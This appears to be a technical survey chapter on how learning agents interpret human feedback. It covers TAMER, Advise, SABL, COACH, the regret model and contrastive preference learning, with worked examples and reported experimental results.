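In *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal concede that having to micromanage the learner is a drawback of TAMER. They reply that far-sighted learners demand less of the trainer when they work but are much harder to design, and that TAMER outperformed the best of them at the time on many complex tasks. Knox and Stone's later experiments on discounting support this reply for tasks that end at a goal. A good model also reduces the trainer's work. A Tetris board has more than 2^200 possible states, and the trainers can have judged only a tiny fraction of them.

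A second drawback is that the learner acquires a policy without a goal, so the trainer has to teach it again after a change such as a blocked route. The researchers also see an advantage in leaving the choice of behaviour to the trainer, since she can teach whatever she prefers and change her mind later. People using the same method could teach Nexi, a mobile robot, either to follow them or to avoid them.

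Knox and Stone also accept that the teacher's knowledge limits the learner's performance. For the bowling agents to surpass their trainers, the model had to generalise correctly from the throws a trainer had judged to new ones. The original TAMER's model could not do this from images. Better generalisation won't help if the trainer's judgement is wrong. If she gives negative feedback to every sacrifice in checkers, the learner will avoid even the sacrifices that win games, since it never checks the outcome.

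The view also implies that feedback on an action should stay the same as long as the action's long-term effects do. Knox and Stone doubted from the start that it would. Knox and colleagues describe someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall, who at first rewards the dog for approaching the wall and later saves the larger rewards for touching the circle. Their remedy is to give recent feedback more weight. This keeps the model up to date for actions the learner still takes, but its predictions for other actions may date from when the trainer praised more readily. If she then praises a good action more faintly, the predicted feedback for that action can fall below that for a worse action she once praised warmly.

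*Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a successor to GUIDE, turns ratings into comparisons between pieces of behaviour within a short time window, so a rating from the tenth minute no longer has to mean the same as one from the first.

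## The view that feedback is evidence of what the teacher wants

Some algorithms assume that the teacher has a target policy in mind, which the learner cannot observe, and treat each piece of feedback as evidence of what that policy is. The learner follows the policy that best explains the evidence and does not try to maximise the feedback. Fainter praise for a good action, which can mislead TAMER, would still make this kind of learner more confident that the action is right.

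*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues) illustrates the difference with a two-year-old whose parents give him candy when he first uses the toilet. He could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be correct because his parents rewarded it. In the second case, he has no reason to stop when the candy runs out.

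The change also affects what repeated feedback means. Suppose a trainer says "good" ten times for the same step. A reward maximiser has collected ten rewards, while TAMER's prediction for the step settles near +1. With each repetition, a learner that treats feedback as evidence becomes more confident that the step is right, but it doesn't value the step more highly.

### Updating a belief about the target policy

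Ho and colleagues describe a learner of this kind, which they call action-signalling. It begins with a probability for every policy the teacher might have in mind. After each piece of feedback, it asks how likely the teacher would have been to give that feedback if she were teaching a particular policy. It multiplies the policy's probability by the answer, does the same for every other policy, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and over a whole session it gives:

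P(policy | session) ∝ P(policy) × P(feedback 1 | action 1, policy) × P(feedback 2 | action 2, policy) × …

To act, the learner adds up the probabilities of the policies that recommend each action in its current state and takes the action with the highest total.

The calculation needs a model of how the teacher gives feedback. Ho and colleagues let feedback f be any number from −1 to 1. The likelihood of f is 1 / (1 + e^(−βf)) if the action agrees with the policy and 1 / (1 + e^(βf)) if it doesn't. A higher β means the learner expects feedback to follow correctness more closely. If β is 2, feedback of +1 has a likelihood of 0.88 for a correct action and 0.12 for an incorrect one.

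In the corridor, the learner can go left or right in both A and B, so there are four possible policies. Suppose each starts with probability 0.25. The learner goes right in A and the teacher gives +1. The two policies that go right in A rise to 0.44 each and the other two fall to 0.06, so the learner is now 88% sure that right is correct in A. A second +1 would make it 98% sure. Even faint praise of +0.2 multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so it always raises the learner's confidence in the action. Feedback of 0 is equally likely whether or not the action is correct, so it changes nothing.

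Ho and colleagues designed this learner to contrast with reward maximisers. In their experiments, people strongly tended to use feedback as a signal rather than as a reward.

### The Advise rule

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues had earlier derived a simple rule for binary critiques. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that the person knows the right answer, but that noise sometimes reverses the label before it reaches the learner. The consistency, C, is the probability that a label is not reversed. Advise also assumes that errors in different labels are independent, and that before any feedback an action has an even chance of being optimal.

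Suppose an action has received r labels of "right" and w of "wrong". If the action is optimal, the probability of those labels is C^r × (1 − C)^w. If it isn't, the probability is (1 − C)^r × C^w. Since both possibilities started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is optimal as the first of these quantities divided by their sum. Dividing top and bottom by C^w × (1 − C)^w leaves only the surplus of "right" over "wrong" labels, D = r − w:

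Probability that the action is optimal = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

If C is 0.8 and D is 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. A single "right" label gives 0.8, and a surplus of three gives 0.98. Twelve "right" and ten "wrong" labels give the same 0.94 as two "right" labels, because the other ten of each cancel. If C is 0.5, the answer is always 0.5, since the labels are no better than coin tosses.

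This is the same kind of update as the action-signalling learner's. Each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by C / (1 − C), which is 4 when C is 0.8. A teacher with a β of 2 who always gives +1 or −1 corresponds to a C of 0.88.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that the person considers only one action optimal in each state, so a label on one action changes the probabilities of the others. With four possible actions and a C of 0.8, a single "right" raises the probability that an action is optimal from 0.25 to 0.57. A single "wrong" lowers it to 0.08 and raises each of the other three to only 0.31. The learner multiplies these probabilities by its own estimates of how likely each action is to be optimal, which it derives from environmental reward.

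The teacher in these experiments was a program. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tried the algorithm with 26 people, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move, so it was fairly clear which move a key press referred to. The researchers set C to 0.7 and had a learner play 1,000 games using the labels, with a win worth 500 points. On one board, the learner averaged 426 points with no teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher that knew a winning policy, and 462 with people. On the other board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The researchers had expected people to teach slightly worse than the simulated teacher.

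The simulated teacher had found one way to win and labeled every departure from it bad, including moves that belonged to other winning strategies. Human teachers approved of several winning strategies. The result supports using labels as evidence, but it counts against the assumption that a teacher has a single optimal action in mind. Cederborg and colleagues had used the version of the rule that judges each action separately, which allows more than one action to be good.

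### SABL and the meaning of silence

Advise learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback, while Cobot and the robot arm of Chisari and colleagues each gave silence a fixed meaning. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, argue that the meaning of silence depends on the trainer's habits. Their algorithm is Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL).

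In SABL's model, the trainer first compares the action with her target policy and misjudges it with probability ε. If she thinks the action is correct, she stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it is incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise punishes it. The probability of silence is therefore:

After a correct action: (1 − ε) × μ+ + ε × μ−

After an incorrect action: ε × μ+ + (1 − ε) × μ−

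A trainer who praises most correct actions and ignores most incorrect ones might have μ+ at 0.1, μ− at 0.9 and ε at 0.05. She is silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones, so silence is about six times as likely after a mistake. If she instead punishes most incorrect actions and ignores most correct ones, the two figures swap and silence suggests that the action was correct. If both μ values are 0.1, silence is equally likely either way and provides no information. Her habits don't affect the meaning of explicit feedback, because praise is always 19 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one.

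People differ in these habits. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) classified 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded explicitly to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones. In 125 sessions the trainer was reward-focused, responding to most correct actions but not to most incorrect ones. In 93 the trainer was balanced, responding to most actions of both kinds. Only 6 were punishment-focused, and in 3 the trainer seldom responded. The researchers compare the reward-focused trainers to dog trainers who give treats for good behaviour and withhold them otherwise.

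A learner usually doesn't know its trainer's habits in advance, so Loftin and colleagues developed I-SABL, a version that infers them. Suppose explicit feedback has already shown which action is correct in one situation. If the trainer praised that action and said nothing about the others, she is probably reward-focused, and the learner can use her silences in other situations as evidence of mistakes. I-SABL makes this inference by weighing each possible policy under every combination of μ+ and μ−, rather than fixing one combination at the start.

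Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms with an animated dog in a corn field. Every two seconds a rat approached from one of twelve points, and people used the keyboard to teach the dog to run towards it. The dog could move in four directions and had no information about the points' relative positions. The researchers compared SABL with two learners that treated feedback as numbers. One ignored silence, like TAMER, and the other counted it as 0, like Cobot. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that ignored silence and 19% for the one that counted it as 0.

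In another study, with 43 people from dog-training forums, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two performed about equally until they had learned three-quarters of the task, which would be expected if I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence. SABL's success rate was less than half its rate in the earlier study, so results on this task evidently depend a good deal on who does the training.

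In Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man study, teachers were silent 30% of the time, and the researchers tried counting silence as good or as bad. Counting it as good worked better, even when they had told people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. This seems to conflict with Loftin and colleagues' studies, in which many reward-focused trainers used silence to mean that a move was bad. But the recorded Pac-Man games contained mostly sensible moves, and the learner also learned more when every move was labelled "good" than when every move was labelled "bad". Counting silence as good may therefore have worked better because most of the recorded moves were sensible, rather than because people meant silence as approval.

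### Why feedback should work as information

The success of these algorithms shows that feedback can serve as evidence. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that people should use one another's feedback this way because a teacher, unlike an environment, often already knows which actions lead to good results. A learner who interprets the teacher's feedback can gain that knowledge. A bee sting, by contrast, carries no message, so a learner can only avoid being stung again.

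They describe a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If his praise is only a reward, sharing stops being worthwhile when he leaves the room. If it is information, she may keep sharing after the praise stops. She may infer that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends, and continue while she finds out whether it does. She may also come to value sharing for its own sake.

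A single piece of feedback can also inform a learner about later consequences. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair, from which he could reach a shiny object on the kitchen counter. His mother knows the object is a knife and scolds him. If he takes the scolding as a judgment about the value of climbing onto the chair, he can infer that something it leads to is bad, because an action's value depends on what follows it. A learner that only associates the scolding with whatever is nearby has no more reason to avoid the knife than the refrigerator.

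Ho and colleagues add that teaching a reward-maximising learner by rewarding each step is hard, because the teacher has to make sure that the learner cannot collect more praise by going back and repeating a step. In their own account, the effort shifts to the learner, who must recognise that someone is trying to teach and infer what the teacher values. They suggest this is why rewarding and punishing others in order to teach them is common among people but rare among other animals, though they concede that it may just be hard to detect in animals.

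They also acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested these abilities with evaluative feedback. Most of their evidence comes from studies of imitation. In one study that did use rewards, children received either stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, they were still eating more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. That is hard to explain if they were eating only to earn the reward. But it doesn't show that they inferred anything about the experimenter's values, since they may have grown used to the taste.

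Punishment is a useful test of this view because it might seem to work only by being unpleasant. In four experiments, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected harmless punishments that communicated a message to be as effective as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred the harmless kind. People readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected the punishment to teach more when its message was easier to infer. These findings are good evidence that people think of punishment as communication, but weaker evidence about how much a punished person learns, because they mostly concern what people expect or prefer.

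*Social is special* and SABL differ on what a teacher's silence means. Ho and colleagues hold that a learner should neither raise nor lower an action's value when it gets no feedback, which explains why the daughter keeps sharing. Under SABL, however, a learner with a reward-focused trainer takes silence during a lesson as a sign of error. The two positions are compatible if the learner can tell whether a silent teacher is watching and has chosen not to respond, or has left.

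### Inferring a reward instead of a policy

The learners described so far infer which action the teacher wants in each state. A learner could instead infer a hidden reward function that represents the teacher's goal, and use it to work out which actions to take. It would still treat the feedback as evidence about this reward, not as the reward itself.

The corridor example shows the advantage. After one +1 for going right in A, the action-signalling learner was 88% sure about A but undecided about B, because the four policies treated the two cells separately. Suppose the learner instead considers only whether the teacher wants it to reach the right-hand end or the left-hand end. The same +1 then makes it 88% sure that it should go right in both cells.

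Loftin and colleagues used this idea to apply SABL to a grid of 15 by 15 squares. The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so they considered only policies that were optimal for some plausible reward. The trainer could have any of 48 goals and might or might not want the learner to avoid each of two types of obstacle, which made 192 candidates. With a simulated trainer who responded to most actions, I-SABL identified the right one after an average of 44 steps, far fewer than the grid's 225 squares.

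Jeon, Milli and Dragan give a general account of such inference in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). They treat whatever a person does to guide a learner as a choice among options, each of which stands for some behaviour. A person is more likely to choose an option if the behaviour it stands for earns more of the reward she has in mind:

P(choice) ∝ e^(β × reward of the behaviour it stands for)

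When a teacher gives feedback, "good" stands for what the learner did and "bad" for what she had expected it to do. Suppose the learner in the corridor reaches the right-hand end when the teacher had expected it to go left. If she wants it at the right-hand end, what it did is worth 1 and what she expected is worth 0, so with a β of 2 she says "good" with probability 0.88. If she wants it at the left-hand end, the values swap and the probability is 0.12. The learner can apply Bayes' rule to these probabilities as before.

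When a person compares two clips, the same formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF. Jeon, Milli and Dragan also apply it to demonstrations, corrections and a person's decision to switch a robot off. Since these are all evidence about the same reward, a learner can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods.

Inferring a reward matters most when the task changes. If a route is blocked, a learner that has inferred the goal can plan a detour, provided it knows the new layout, while a learner that knows only the target policy has to be taught again. Knox and Stone's far-sighted learner can also plan a detour, but it needs the teacher's feedback to work as a reward.

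Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour on the original task. If the best route never passes an obstacle, the learner cannot tell from the trainer's feedback on that route whether she minds obstacles. It may learn exactly the behaviour she wants on that task and still choose wrongly once someone moves the obstacles into its path.

A reward can also be the wrong thing to infer. Cederborg and colleagues give the example of dancing, where the moves matter and the dancer may finish in the same place whichever moves she makes. A learner that assumes the goal is to reach some place would interpret praise for a dance step as evidence of which place the teacher wants it to reach. Inferring the policy directly avoids this mistake, but the teacher then has to cover more of the task.

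### When the model of the teacher is wrong

All of these methods depend on a model of how the teacher produces feedback. A mistake in that model can make the learner too cautious, too confident or wrong about what the teacher wants.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with wrong values of C in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The simulated teacher responded half the time and was right 80% of the time. When the learner assumed a C of 0.55, it did about as well as with no feedback. At that value, two surplus "right" labels raise an action's probability only to 0.60, instead of the 0.94 given by the correct C of 0.8. Assuming a C of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. With a C of 1.0, a single mistaken "wrong" lowers an action's probability to 0. The learner then avoids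 the action, so the teacher cannot correct her mistake.

Wrong assumptions about habits can do more damage. In the grid, Loftin and colleagues paired simulated trainers with learners that assumed various habits, and counted the steps each learner took to identify the target policy:

| Trainer's actual habit | I-SABL (infers the habit) | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
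|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | failed in most runs | 51 |

A learner that wrongly assumes its trainer is balanced ignores her silences and takes longer, but it still learns the task. A learner that assumes the opposite habit does worse than one that ignores silence, because when a reward-focused trainer says nothing about a mistake, the learner multiplies the odds that the action was correct by about six. I-SABL avoids this failure, and it performed within the margin of error of a learner that knew the trainer's habit from the start. However, these trainers followed SABL's model exactly, and people may not.

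People probably violate the model's assumption that errors are independent. Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Suppose a teacher wrongly believes that a good move is bad and says so five times. Advise counts this one mistaken belief as five separate pieces of evidence, so with a C of 0.7 it lowers the move's probability to 0.014, and further repetition would lower it more.

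Teachers may also have goals beyond conveying the target behaviour. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* presents a model in which people decide whether to punish partly by considering what observers will think of their motives. In three experiments with 1,254 people, *What people learn from punishment* found that observers infer the norm and judge the punisher's motives and legitimacy at the same time. A harsh punishment may therefore show that the act was seriously wrong or that the punisher wanted to look strict. Advise and SABL have no term for the teacher's reputation, so they would attribute the punishment entirely to the act.

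The usual reply is to have the learner infer the model of the teacher too. I-SABL infers the teacher's habits of silence. Griffith and colleagues propose estimating C during training, and Cederborg and colleagues suggest interpreting silence differently for each teacher. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest a learner that infers what type of feedback the person is giving and adapts to it.

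Such inference can only choose among the models the designer has included. Advise and SABL both assume that praise refers to the action just taken, so they would misinterpret the praise that Sophie's trainers gave in advance, whatever the values of C or the μ parameters. The feedback may also fit two models equally well. In the corridor, a teacher who wants the learner to go right and is correct 80% of the time produces the same labels, on average, as one who wants it to go left and is correct 20% of the time. The learner must either assume that teachers are usually correct or use environmental reward to find out which way leads to the goal.

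## The view that feedback compares an action with a baseline

Parents applaud a toddler for three wobbly steps, but they would worry if a ten-year-old walked the same way. They want both children to walk well, but they compare each child's steps with what that child can already do. TAMER, Advise and SABL omit this comparison because they assume that feedback on an action depends on the action and what the teacher wants, not on how the learner currently behaves.

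Researchers have proposed two baselines for this comparison. If the baseline is the learner's current behaviour, feedback resembles the advantage, and an action that once earned praise can draw criticism as the learner improves. If the baseline is the best possible behaviour, feedback resembles the optimal advantage and does not change with the learner's behaviour.

### The virtual-dog study

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether the learner's behaviour affects the feedback it gets. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow cell on a grid as fast as possible without entering any green cells. After every step, the participant moved a slider with labels for treats, praise, scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers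 coded the slider's position from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at 0.

The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task because of earlier training, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog actually ignored all feedback. It behaved as described for two runs, then took the detour in the third run in all three conditions. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of the third run, which was the same step in every condition.

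| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback on the test step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad and criticise it otherwise. Feedback differed significantly between the bad condition and each of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, meaning that the feedback on an action depends on how the learner currently behaves.

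The results don't match the advantage exactly. The detour is better than what a bad dog usually does and worse than what a good dog usually does, so the advantage has the right sign in those conditions. But an action that the learner always takes has an advantage of 0, and the alright dog, which had always taken the detour, got −18.3 for it. Comparison with the best route doesn't explain the results either, because the detour is worse than that route by the same amount in every condition. Participants seem to have disliked the detour itself but given the bad dog credit for improving.

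MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could explain why trainers often give less feedback as a session goes on. But fatigue is a poor explanation for the results of the dog study. Participants rated every step, and all of them reached the test step in the third run. A tired participant might leave the slider near 0, but would have no reason to praise a bad dog and criticise a good one.

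Changed expectations are harder to rule out. Participants in the bad condition had heard that the dog was bad, seen an example of bad behaviour and then watched two bad runs. They may have compared the detour with what they expected to see, without forming a view of the dog's policy. A trainer's expectations usually match the learner's policy, but they differ if the learner improves faster than the trainer notices. Expectations of progress could also explain the −18.3, since those participants had already judged the same detour twice and the dog had not responded. An experiment could separate expectation from observed behaviour by showing two groups the same runs with different descriptions of the dog.

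### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that policy-dependent feedback is useful as well as common, because it allows three strategies that animal trainers use. Suppose that, from the dog's starting cell, the route through the green has a value of 1, the detour 2 and the shortest permitted route 3. While the dog nearly always walks through the green, the detour has an advantage of about +1 and the shortest route about +2. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will give differential feedback, praising both routes, and the shortest more strongly. As the dog adopts the detour, the detour's advantage falls towards 0 and the praise fades, which MacGlashan and colleagues call diminishing returns. Once the dog has learned the shortest route, the detour has an advantage of about −1, so the trainer criticises the detour she used to praise. They call this policy shaping,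 though it is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' algorithm of that name.

Each strategy has a practical benefit. Differential feedback draws the learner's attention to the most important improvements. Diminishing returns let the trainer phase out feedback without announcing that training is over. Policy shaping lets her encourage a step in the right direction even if the learner has never tried the best action.

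The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues designed for such feedback is Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a running estimate of V. After each step, the critic computes how much better or worse things went than expected:

reward + gamma × V of the new state − V of the old state

When the value estimates are accurate, the average of this quantity for a given action is that action's advantage. If a person's feedback already approximates the advantage, the learner can use it directly, without a reward or an estimate of V.

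A policy usually has many adjustable numbers, written together as θ. After taking action a in state s and receiving feedback f, COACH makes this update:

change in θ = learning rate × f × (gradient of π(s, a)) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and its gradient is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence leaves its probability unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions getting feedback more often than rare ones.

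In the corridor, suppose a single number θ sets the probability p of going right in A, with p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The gradient of p is p × (1 − p). After a step to the right, the rule changes θ by the learning rate × f × (1 − p), and after a step to the left by −(learning rate) × f × p. For the learner that tosses a coin, the advantage is +0.065 for going right and −0.065 for going left, so praise for going right and criticism for going left both raise θ by about 0.032 times the learning rate.

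This works because of a result about policy gradients by Sutton and colleagues. The gradient of the expected return with respect to θ is the gradient of each action's probability times that action's Q under the current policy, summed over all actions and over the states the learner visits. The COACH update equals this sum on average if the feedback equals Q. Subtracting the same amount from every action's feedback in a state doesn't change the average update, because raising one action's probability lowers the others by the same total. The advantage is Q minus V, so using it as feedback gives the same average update. In the corridor, feedback equal to Q would raise θ by 0.356 after a step to the right and lower it by 0.291 after a step to the left, again times the learning rate. The average is still 0.032, but the individual updates are much larger and partly cancel.

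For the same reason, a trainer who adds a little encouragement to all feedback would not bias COACH's updates on average. The participants' displeasure with the alright dog would not bias the updates either, if they had felt it equally about every action in that cell. The study tested only one action, so it can't show whether they did.

MacGlashan and colleagues claim that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might be better. The claim holds if the average feedback equals Q or the advantage under the learner's current policy, plus or minus an amount that is the same for all actions in a state. The feedback must also concern states and actions that the current policy produces. To meet these conditions exactly, the trainer would have to know the learner's policy. In practice she can only estimate it from the learner's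 behavior, and the theorem does not cover feedback that only resembles the advantage.

### The robot that unlearned

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of −1, +1 or +4. COACH assigned feedback to events six steps back, about 0.2 seconds, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also passed some of the feedback to earlier steps through an eligibility trace, a decaying record of recent actions. For feedback of −1 or +1, the record faded by 5% per step, so an action one second earlier got about a fifth as much credit. For +4, it faded by only 0.01% per step, so an action a minute earlier still got more than four-fifths as much.

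The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. To teach it to go to a cylinder, the trainer used a method called luring. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally gave feedback of +4 to reinforce the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget earlier lessons.

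The researchers then set up a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned a correct action. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer rewarded staying with many rapid presses, which the system added together, and then taught the robot to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. After the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward instead.

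Suppose TAMER predicts +5 for staying and +3 for moving forward. A single +1 for staying pulls the prediction for staying down towards 1, and once it falls below 3, the robot moves forward instead. In COACH, the same +1 makes staying more likely, so faint praise for a correct action cannot make the robot less likely to choose it.

This case shows that TAMER can fail when praise becomes fainter, but not how often it would fail with ordinary trainers. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports. TAMER had succeeded in earlier studies with people who didn't know the algorithm. COACH allows for fading praise, but this has its own risks. If a trainer keeps criticising an action because she hasn't noticed that it is now the best available, COACH will make that action less likely.

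### Comparison with the best behaviour

The regret model of Knox and colleagues uses a different baseline, since it measures each clip's shortfall from optimal behaviour.

For a single step whose outcome involves no chance, the regret is the best return available before the step, minus the reward for the step and the best return available after it:

regret of a step = V*(old state) − [reward + V*(new state)]

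V* is the value of a state to a learner that acts optimally from then on. When the regrets of successive steps are added without discounting, the values of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. That leaves:

regret of a clip = V*(first state) − [sum of rewards + V*(last state)]

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal on a long track and loses 1 point per step, so V* is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away. Its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. In another clip it takes two steps away from the goal and ends seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regret model puts the difference in regret into the same kind of formula:

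Probability that a person prefers clip 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(regret 1 − regret 2))

It predicts that people will choose the clip that moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

If the outcome depends on chance, a bad decision can turn out well. Knox and colleagues don't want buying a lottery ticket to count as a good decision just because the ticket won, so they replace the reward and value that actually followed an action with the average for that action. The regret of a step becomes V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the negative of the optimal advantage. A clip therefore has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise.

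### What the comparisons can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons generated by regret identify the optimal policies, assuming an unlimited number of comparisons covering every possible pair of clips of a given length. A reward function that fits these comparisons perfectly has exactly the same optimal policies as the person's own reward function, though the two functions may differ.

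Optimal clips all have zero regret, so they rank above all others. Any reward that reproduces the person's choices must put the same clips at the top. Those clips show which actions are optimal in each state, which determines the optimal policies. The proof holds for any formula for choice probabilities in which people choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal.

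The partial-return model has no such guarantee. One counterexample is a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, which makes it better than the safe action, but −0.5 if the prize is 9, which makes it worse. Someone who always chooses the clip with the higher reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so you can't tell from their choices whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers both gambling clips to the safe one if the prize is 11, even the clip that loses, and prefers the safe clip if the prize is 9.

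The partial-return model also fails in tasks that can end early, such as the corridor, because comparisons under this model can't determine whether a constant has been added to every reward. If the clips are a single step long, the comparisons can't determine gamma either.

These results apply to ideal data. Real people may not know the best policy, but the regret model assumes they can at least tell optimal clips from suboptimal ones. Knox and colleagues therefore tested the model on a task designed to make the optimal behaviour hard to work out. A delivery van drove around a 10-by-10 grid, earning $50 for reaching its destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep. Ordinary road cost $1 per cell and brick road $2, while coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. Participants learned these amounts, practised driving the van and then compared clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood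 the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

The average loss on these choices, which is lower when a model predicts better, was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to giving the choices people made a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted people better, but much of their behaviour remained unexplained.

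A separate analysis supports the idea that people consider more than the rewards in a clip. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's situation improved more. The regret model also learned near-optimal driving from small sets of comparisons more often than the partial-return model did, though both learned to drive well from large sets.

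### A policy without a reward model

The regret model is harder to use than the partial-return model because an algorithm can calculate regret only if it knows the best policy for the current reward, which changes repeatedly during training. Knox and colleagues approximated the necessary values, but their method suits small grids better than robots with cameras.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by leaving out the reward. They use a version of reinforcement learning called maximum entropy, in which the learner gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. The size of the bonus depends on a number, α. In this version, the optimal policy and the optimal advantage determine each other exactly:

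optimal advantage of an action = α × log(probability that the optimal policy takes it)

If α is 1, an action that the optimal policy takes 90% of the time has an advantage of about −0.1, and one that it takes 10% of the time has an advantage of about −2.3. The regret model uses only advantages, so Hejna and colleagues replace each one with the logarithm of the probability that the learner's policy gives the action. They adjust that policy to make people's choices as likely as possible under the model.

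Suppose α is 1 and there is no discounting. The learner gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 in their states, and the two actions in a second clip probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.3 and 0.06, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.06), or 83%. If the person does prefer it, training makes its actions somewhat more likely relative to those in the second clip. If she prefers the second clip, training makes a larger adjustment in the opposite direction.

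Contrastive preference learning is supervised learning, so it doesn't require fitting a reward model or running reinforcement learning afterwards. It applies to sequences of steps, while direct preference optimization does something similar for whole answers from a language model. Hejna and colleagues prove that contrastive preference learning recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if people follow the regret model. Adding a constant to every advantage is also no longer a problem, because the action probabilities in each state must still add up to 1.

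With limited data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues counter this by giving rejected clips less weight. In simulated tasks where a robot learned to handle objects from camera images, their method matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast and using about a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it outperformed them on five of six tasks. These experiments show that the method is efficient, but they don't test whether people judge by regret.

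### Can human data tell the baselines apart?

The dog study and the delivery study seem to support different baselines, but their participants had different tasks. Trainers in the dog study rated a learner they had watched over several runs, while judges in the delivery study compared separate clips and had no particular learner to follow. People may well use the learner's behaviour as the baseline in the first task and the best behaviour in the second.

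Comparisons also conceal part of what they would need to reveal. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, point out that the optimal advantage assumes optimal behaviour after the action, whoever produced the clip. They propose a version of regret in which the learner continues with its own policy, while the standard of comparison is still the best policy. For the learner that tosses a coin in the corridor, the three scores are:

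| Score | "Right" in A | "Left" in A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Advantage for the current learner | +0.065 | −0.065 | 0.13 |
| Negative regret as defined by Cho and colleagues | −0.188 | −0.317 | 0.13 |

The two steps differ by the same amount under each of the last two scores, because both start in A and the baseline cancels. A person's choice between the steps therefore cannot show which of these baselines she has in mind. It can only give evidence about the future she imagines, which affects the size of the difference. A rating can show more because, in this table, praise for "right" fits only the current learner's advantage.

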